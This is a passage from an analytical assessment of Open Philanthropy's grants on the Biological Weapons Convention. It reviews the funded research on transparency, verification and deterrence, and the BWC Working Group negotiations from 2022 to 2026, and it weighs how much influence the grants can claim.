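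Few of the other grants have as much demonstrated influence. A study became a paper, which a government presented to the other states parties within a year of the workshops' start. But UNIDIR presented its own study of the subject at the same session, and earlier proposals had come up in treaty meetings, so the idea was not the Federation's alone. The grant probably helped to organise support for an idea that already had some.

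After the study ended, the InterAcademy Partnership held a two-day trial run in Trieste in February 2024, described in its *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024). According to UNIDIR, the design that states have since discussed would pair a body open to all of them with a smaller reporting committee. This looks like a compromise on size and membership, which had divided the Federation's workshops.

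Open Philanthropy paid $25,000 for Biosecure's 2018 study of possible campaigns to strengthen society's norm against biological weapons and make an arms race less likely. The study was more about public attitudes than how the treaty works. Biosecure was to compare the feasibility, costs and benefits of different models. Open Philanthropy gave no findings on its page for the contract, and the study may have been meant mainly as advice to the funder. None of Open Philanthropy's later treaty grants was for such a campaign. The study could have been worth the money if it persuaded Open Philanthropy not to fund one, but the public record does not show whether it did.

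### NTI's case for transparency

NTI's 2025 transparency report has the clearest link to Open Philanthropy of any work here. Stiefel and colleagues thanked the funder and wrote that the project "would not have been possible" without its support. Jaime Yassif, one of the six authors, had investigated NTI's first large grant while working at Open Philanthropy. The team interviewed specialists and brought more than 30 experts to a workshop in Amsterdam in autumn 2024.

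The authors looked for measures stronger than the current annual reports but easier to achieve than full verification. They did not argue for a full verification system, on which they saw no consensus even among biosecurity experts. On-site options included sampling wastewater, reading procurement records and interviewing staff. Off site, analysts could use satellite images, scientific publications and trade data, often without the laboratory's consent.

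The report's main recommendations were to agree on which threats to look for, test whether AI can find warning signs in public data, and run trial site visits that include sampling. It also called for better annual reports, a standard process for assessing compliance, and a larger secretariat that could eventually become a full implementing organisation. It suggested that smaller groups of willing countries could start on their own where the treaty's consensus rule blocked progress. Two of its ideas, open-source monitoring and help for whistleblowers, had appeared on the funder's 2022 project list.

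The argument holds only if peaceful research follows patterns that analysts can learn, a weapons programme departs from those patterns in ways that show up in the data, and someone can follow up the anomaly. In that case, transparency forces a cheating state to spend more on hiding its work, even if some cheating goes undetected.

The report's best historical example shows how much the last premise requires. In 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents proving that Iraq had imported more growth medium than civilian uses could explain. This trade data served as a first check. It did not prove that Iraq had a weapons programme, but the officials eventually admitted to one after follow-up questioning.

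But the UN had forced Iraq to accept those inspectors' powers after the 1991 Gulf War, and Stiefel and colleagues themselves classed the inspections as coercive. A voluntary system would have no such powers over a state that denied everything. Public trade statistics are also less useful than the Iraqi documents, because they usually give national totals and don't identify the buyer. The states with the least to hide are probably also the most willing to open their laboratories.

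Despite this objection, voluntary visits can still calm unfounded suspicions between states that are both complying, which has some value if mistaken fears could start an arms race. The objection does mean that the case for transparency is stronger as a way to reassure states than as a way to detect violations.

Later in 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would use AI to help uphold the ban on biological weapons. NTI welcomed this as an approach it had long supported, according to its *Reducing State Biological Weapons Risks*. The timing fits the report's recommendation on AI, but there is no evidence that the report influenced the speech.

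### The INTENT paper and NTI's competition

NTI also publishes work that these grants did not commission. In *The INTENT Framework* (2025), for example, Bijl, Cürük and Ding proposed a way of grading biological facilities. They wrote it for the same competition for newcomers that produced the Cropper proposal. General support for NTI may have helped fund the competition, but the paper is weak evidence of what the funder wanted or what NTI believes. Another entry published by NTI, *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), calls for a broader definition of biological weapons, while Bijl and her co-authors argued that the existing definition needs no change.

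INTENT stands for indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Assessors would score a facility on each of the four and average the scores to place it in one of four tiers. Tier 1 means strong safeguards and openness, and Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence. The graded score was meant to cause less diplomatic trouble than a verdict of guilty or innocent.

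Averaging the scores is a weakness because it can hide a high technical risk. A facility with the worst score of 4 for technical risk, but with perfect paperwork and a 1 on everything else, would average 1.75. That is closest to Tier 2, the grade for research that is probably peaceful but has uneven safeguards. A well-run weapons programme could have similar scores, and a poor country's underfunded public health laboratory could easily get a worse average.

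Bijl and colleagues acknowledged other difficulties, including fears of industrial espionage and a lack of trained auditors. They also accepted that combining accidents with deliberate violations could blur the difference between them, but saw an advantage in doing so, because assessors could act on dangerous negligence without proving hostile intent.

### Making the weapons unattractive

NTI's other line of work concerns what a state expects to gain from biological weapons. Its 2024 essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* was an early product, and the work fits the purposes of Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant. The article *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* makes the case most clearly. It sets out three ways to change a state's calculation: more transparency, better ways to trace the source of a biological event, and a clear system of accountability for violations.

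A simple version of the calculation has three quantities: the gain that a state expects from the weapons, the chance that others will identify it as a violator, and the penalty it would then suffer. The weapons are unattractive if the chance multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain. With a 10 per cent chance of being identified, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. Better detection lowers the penalty required, but it does not deter a state that would face no penalty.

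The argument is weakest on the penalty. The most powerful states and their allies may expect little formal punishment because of the Security Council veto. Other governments could still impose sanctions or otherwise retaliate, but they would have to trust the evidence and accept the consequences. NTI also spent several years promoting a Joint Assessment Mechanism, a proposed UN capability for finding the source of pandemics of unknown origin. NTI now describes that effort in the past tense and says it contributed to international discussion, but does not credit it with creating the mechanism.

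The Council on Strategic Risks has concentrated on reducing what an attacker could gain. It argues for deterrence by denial, the idea that an attack is hardly worth attempting against a country that can detect an outbreak early and protect its people quickly. Christine Parthemore and Andy Weber made this case in an article in September 2021, and the Council published a handbook on preventing pandemics and deterring biological weapons that December. Both appeared during the term of Open Philanthropy's second grant, which covered research and workshops on reducing the risks from biological weapons, so the grant probably supported at least some of this work.

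Denial is more practical than accountability because a government can improve its own defences without a finding of guilt or the consent of 188 other states. Better defences also protect against natural epidemics, so the money is useful even if no state ever planned an attack. The argument assumes that the defences would work against whatever weapon an attacker chose, and that the attacker would believe this.

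Present defences are far from that. Cropper and colleagues argued in 2022 that failures of governance undermine deterrence by denial, and cited a 2021 international index in which fewer than 6 per cent of countries regulated dual-use research and about 1 per cent required DNA suppliers to screen orders. Those figures measure safeguards against misuse more than the ability to withstand an attack, but the death toll from COVID-19 also suggests that defences are weak. An attacker could also target a less protected country. A state that researches threats in order to defend against them may alarm its rivals unless it is open about the work.

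The Council's fellowships are harder to assess than its arguments, because they mainly develop people. Eva Siegmann, a visiting fellow at the Council, co-wrote NTI's transparency report, so at least one fellow has done substantial work on the treaty. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for her fellowship.

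## The treaty negotiations from 2022 to 2026, and what the grants can be credited with

Besides research and fellowships, Open Philanthropy paid for meetings where diplomats, officials and scientists could discuss the treaty. It published little about what happened at these meetings.

### The funded meetings

The earliest was a side event during the treaty's annual meeting in December 2017. According to a Good Ventures page, the InterAcademy Partnership presented its experience of involving scientists, particularly those from developing countries, in biosecurity work. The page does not give the attendance or any conclusions.

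Wilton Park hosted the other two gatherings for senior officials and diplomats, one before the Ninth Review Conference in 2022 and the other before a Working Group meeting. Open Philanthropy awarded the second grant in August 2024, so the Working Group meeting was probably the one that December, which ended badly. Open Philanthropy's pages for the two grants have no guest list, agenda or results.

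The travel programme is better documented. It took a small group of early-career people to Geneva from 27 November to 3 December 2022, for the first week of the Review Conference. Open Philanthropy told applicants they could attend the public sessions and any side events open to them, and might be invited to dinners. The conference lasted until 16 December, and the hardest bargaining took place in private in the last two days, so the travellers can have had almost no effect on the result. A fairer test of the programme is whether they went on to work on biological weapons, which Open Philanthropy could find out by asking them.

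### The Ninth Review Conference

When the conference met, Russia had invaded Ukraine and was accusing the United States of involvement in biological weapons laboratories there, and a review conference for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had just failed. Mackby and Katakam (2023) reported in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* that the states still came close to agreeing on a lot. A draft of 15 December would have set up a working group, a scientific advisory body and a group on international cooperation, all of which could have started work at once.

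Most of that was gone a day later. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, consulted delegations until the early morning but could not get agreement on a 14-page review of the treaty's articles. One dispute was over Russian wording about the laboratories in Ukraine. The states also cut back the section on future work. They created the Working Group and told it to recommend how to set up the other two bodies, which the negotiators call mechanisms.

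The Working Group received 60 meeting days, 15 a year from 2023 to 2026. Its mandate covers seven subjects:

- international cooperation and assistance
- developments in science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national laws to carry out the treaty
- help for a state that has been attacked
- the treaty's organisation and finances

Verification was the surprising item, because the states had not formally discussed it for two decades. The United States had helped make this possible in late 2021 by calling for a process to examine compliance. It had also dropped its opposition to a body for international cooperation.

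### The dispute over a binding protocol

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) divides the states into three loose camps. China, Iran and Russia want a single, legally binding agreement on verification, much like the protocol that failed in 2001. Iran's main grievance is sanctions, and China would begin by reviewing the old negotiations. Russia has revived its proposals for lists of pathogens and equipment and for counting materials. Most Western governments reject that approach because the treaty bans purposes rather than particular items.

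The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union oppose treating a single binding instrument as the only way forward. They prefer to improve existing arrangements but do not reject every binding rule. The United States, for example, suggested making some of the voluntary annual reports legally required.

A larger and more varied group of states wants to examine the options before deciding on their legal form. Many of these states would like a binding agreement but have not made it a condition. They have also written joint proposals across the old regional blocs, such as a paper on verification by Denmark, Malawi, Singapore, Uruguay and others.

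Littlewood and Lentzos warned that a few states could block the whole report by insisting on a binding protocol or by refusing any binding measure. The Working Group has so far avoided this by postponing the decision. Guthrie reported in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that by February 2026 the states clearly agreed that the next Review Conference should create another working group, devoted to compliance and verification.

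The states then argued over what the new group should discuss. Some delegations thought a verification system works only if it is binding, while others thought voluntary measures could supplement a binding core. The United States wanted to limit the talks to Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the right to peaceful exchange under Article X. In August the states settled almost all of the list of topics by borrowing language from Article I.

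At best, four years of negotiation will have produced an agreement to continue discussing verification. This affects how to judge the grants, because more than half of Open Philanthropy's treaty-specific money went to verification, and governments may not need the detailed research until the new group meets, after 2027.

### From the collapse of 2024 to the last session

The Working Group's chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, proposed that the states hold a special conference in 2025 to establish the two mechanisms early and then spend the remaining time on the other subjects.

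Russia stopped this on the night of 12 December 2024, according to CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024). Its objection concerned whether one paragraph of the 2022 decisions also applied to the paragraphs on the mechanisms. Meyer wrote the next day that, in practice, the states would have to finish every agenda item before either mechanism could begin. He said the mechanisms would then be "born old" at best.

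CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) reprinted his speech, which Guthrie called the most furious he had seen in international diplomacy. Nearly 40 delegations spoke afterwards, and many expressed regret. Bencini, who had presided when the states adopted the disputed text, rejected Russia's interpretation. The session closed without even a procedural report. In its account, UNODA confirms that a single state objected to the special conference but does not name the state.

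The negotiators spent the next two years on a draft final report. They highlight a paragraph in green once they have agreed on it in a formal meeting, and in yellow if they have done so only in informal talks.

| Session | Share of the draft agreed at the close | Some of the disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh, December 2025 | About half (green only) | Membership and powers of the cooperation body |
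| Eighth, February 2026 | 75% (green and yellow) | Use of consensus in the new bodies; powers of the annual meeting |
| Ninth, August 2026 | 93.5% (green and yellow) | The same two questions, plus sanctions and export controls |

These percentages make the report look closer to completion than it was. Every agreement is provisional, so a state can abandon all of them if the whole text fails. The negotiators also left the hardest questions until last. Importing and exporting countries have argued for decades over whether an importer should be able to challenge a refusal to sell it biological equipment, a decision exporters want to keep for themselves.

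Iran and Russia have objected most. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), Guthrie complained that Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions and wrote that the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the draft.

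But the American position has hardened too. At the August session, the United States was the only country to oppose a text on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that China had initiated with American support. Removing the Russian and Iranian objections would not have been enough to reach agreement.

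On his last working day in Geneva that August, Bencini said he was still optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The tenth and final session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026). When it opened, the states had adopted none of the group's substantive recommendations, and neither mechanism existed. Hürriyet Daily News reported that António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the Tenth Review Conference could act without delay.

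The Review Conference is due in 2027, and the states were to choose its dates at their annual meeting on 14–16 December. Meyer has warned that if the conference only starts a process instead of putting measures into effect, some measures might have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

### The American proposal on AI

President Trump's announcement in September 2025 that the United States would use AI to help verify the treaty has had little visible effect on these negotiations. The American delegation held a side event on the plan in December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended, which CBW Events took as a sign of high-level political interest. Many aspects of the plan were still unresolved.

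In daily reports from the February and August 2026 sessions, Guthrie covers the verification talks in some detail but does not mention the proposal. The American interventions Guthrie describes were about the scope and legal status of verification. The proposal therefore seems not to have become part of the main negotiations, though the United States could still pursue it separately or bring it to the new verification group.

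### Who can take credit for the science mechanism

Scientific advice is the best test of the grants' influence because the sequence of events looks so favourable to them. In 2020, Open Philanthropy funded the Federation of American Scientists to study a scientific advisory body for the treaty. The study became an official working paper in 2021, and in 2022 the treaty's member states agreed to develop such a body.

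But the idea was much older than the grant. Many delegations had long recommended such a body, according to Mackby and Katakam, and it had support in every regional group. Iran had long opposed it. Ljupco Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia worked with delegates for months on its terms of reference and rules. Mackby had presented the Federation's paper herself, but she and Katakam do not credit her project with the outcome in their article. That omission proves little, since a news report is an odd place to claim credit, but the article does show that many other people were working toward the same goal.

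The grant might still have influenced the body's design. The draft of 15 December 2022 already paired an open group with a smaller reporting committee, and negotiators have kept that pairing. They have since limited the committee to 25 members and agreed that the open group will report every year. There is no public evidence that the Federation suggested the combination. Some later details have another known source, the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Meyer based his August 2025 proposals on it, as Guthrie noted in CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025).

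Government working papers that cite the funded research could be better evidence of influence than the Federation's own paper. Littlewood and Lentzos discuss only working papers from governments or groups of governments, and their account of the mechanisms does not mention the Federation. Governments often take up ideas without citing anyone, so this omission counts only slightly against the grant.

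Delegates' recollections would be more useful. Guthrie wrote in CBW Events that several people and organisations had put considerable effort into teaching diplomats about science advice before the 2022 conference. He named nobody, but the Federation's workshops fit that description. He also thought that only a handful of the people in the room in February 2026 had been through that experience, because diplomats change posts every few years. If the workshops helped, much of their benefit may not have lasted beyond the 2022 decision. A funder who wanted diplomats to understand the subject during the detailed drafting would have had to pay for the teaching again.

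Researchers could collect such recollections systematically. For *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of international cooperation under the treaty, a team invited 170 people and offices in 85 countries to interviews, promised not to attribute their answers, and coded the replies by theme. The same method could show who changed delegates' minds about scientific advice. It would cost more than some of the grants, and people tend to remember their own contributions best, but it would be much better than inferring influence from dates.

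The most direct evidence that the Wilton Park gatherings influenced the negotiations would be wording that participants drafted there and governments then proposed in Geneva. Someone with the notes from a retreat could check for this in a few days.

The negotiations give mixed evidence on whether private talks are worth funding. On the first day of the August 2026 session, several delegations refused to confirm paragraphs that they had accepted in informal consultations. In February the French delegation had to wait for instructions from Paris before agreeing to a text. Diplomats who reached an understanding at a country-house retreat would face the same obstacles, although inviting senior officials as well may help. Later in the August session, though, small groups meeting behind closed doors settled several disputes, including the science mechanism's reporting schedule. Those groups had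 the advantage of working on the text under negotiation and reporting back within hours. A retreat weeks before a session lacks that advantage, although it can build trust and test ideas.

Even a small effect might justify the Federation's grant. Suppose the $175,000 study raised the chance that states would eventually create the science body by 10 percentage points. Open Philanthropy would then have paid the equivalent of $1.75 million for the body, which is close to the treaty's 2022 budget of $1.8 million. If the increase were only 1 percentage point, the equivalent would be $17.5 million, or nearly ten years of that budget. The evidence does not show which figure is closer, and the study could have had no effect. The grant's value also depends on whether the body gives useful advice if it is created.

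The science mechanism's fate also depends on the cooperation mechanism, which the treaty grants barely touched. Some delegations insist that the two have equal prominence, and negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the two texts mirror each other. Developing countries have wanted a cooperation body since the protocol talks of the 1990s. Open Philanthropy's 2017 side event dealt with scientists from developing countries, but none of its nine treaty grants had the cooperation mechanism as its stated purpose. Research on how to make that mechanism work might have helped the science mechanism more than another study of scientific advice would.

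### Outside views of this kind of funding

Guthrie, Mackby and Katakam, and Littlewood and Lentzos all know the treaty well. None of them assesses Open Philanthropy's grants, but some of their remarks are relevant to what a private donor can achieve.

Littlewood and Lentzos think the treaty cannot become stronger unless governments pay for more meetings and staff. If states refuse to increase their contributions, they wrote, "work may as well end now". On this view, research and retreats are of little use unless public money follows. A defender could reasonably answer that the grants were meant to help governments decide what to pay for. The value of the grants would then depend on governments that have often paid late.

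Guthrie argued in CBW Events that the cooperation mechanism would have no practical effect if it only redirected money to projects that would have happened anyway. The same test applies to private grants, and the small ones may fail it. Wilton Park belongs to the British government, which could easily have found $48,000 for a retreat. Governments also pay for people to attend the treaty's meetings, and in August 2026 five governments and the EU sponsored 33 experts from developing countries. The people whose travel Open Philanthropy funded were a different group, chosen for their interest in catastrophic risks, so the travel funding probably did add something, at least for those who went. The evidence does not show whether another donor would have funded the retreats.

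The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) takes a more favourable view. In its *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix argued that outside organisations can explain science to diplomats, develop practical tools and help short-staffed delegations. As a major grantee, NTI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Guthrie's reports support part of it. In August, several delegations had only one person available most of the time and could not follow the parallel groups. In February, many of the delegates who spoke about scientific advice clearly had no experience of it.

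Open Philanthropy's size raises a different concern. If it and its allies supply most of the philanthropic money for work on catastrophic biological risks, specialists may hesitate to criticise it, and subjects that do not interest it may go unstudied. Its grantees have published differing views on verification, which suggests it does not dictate their conclusions. Some subjects may still be neglected, however, possibly including the cooperation mechanism. In the treaty talks, governments decide what to adopt, and $813,000 over seven years is unlikely to have given any donor much power over them.

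The states are having a similar argument about the planned cooperation fund. One proposal would let large donors observe the small committee overseeing it. Some delegations feared that this would give donors too much influence, while others feared that donors would give less without it. The United States has also resisted wording that would let the fund take money from anyone other than the treaty's member states, though every other delegation that spoke on the point in August wanted a wider pool of donors. The delegates were mainly thinking of the EU, but the wording would presumably cover private foundations too. If the American objection prevails, foundations that want to support cooperation under the treaty will have to keep doing so outside the fund.
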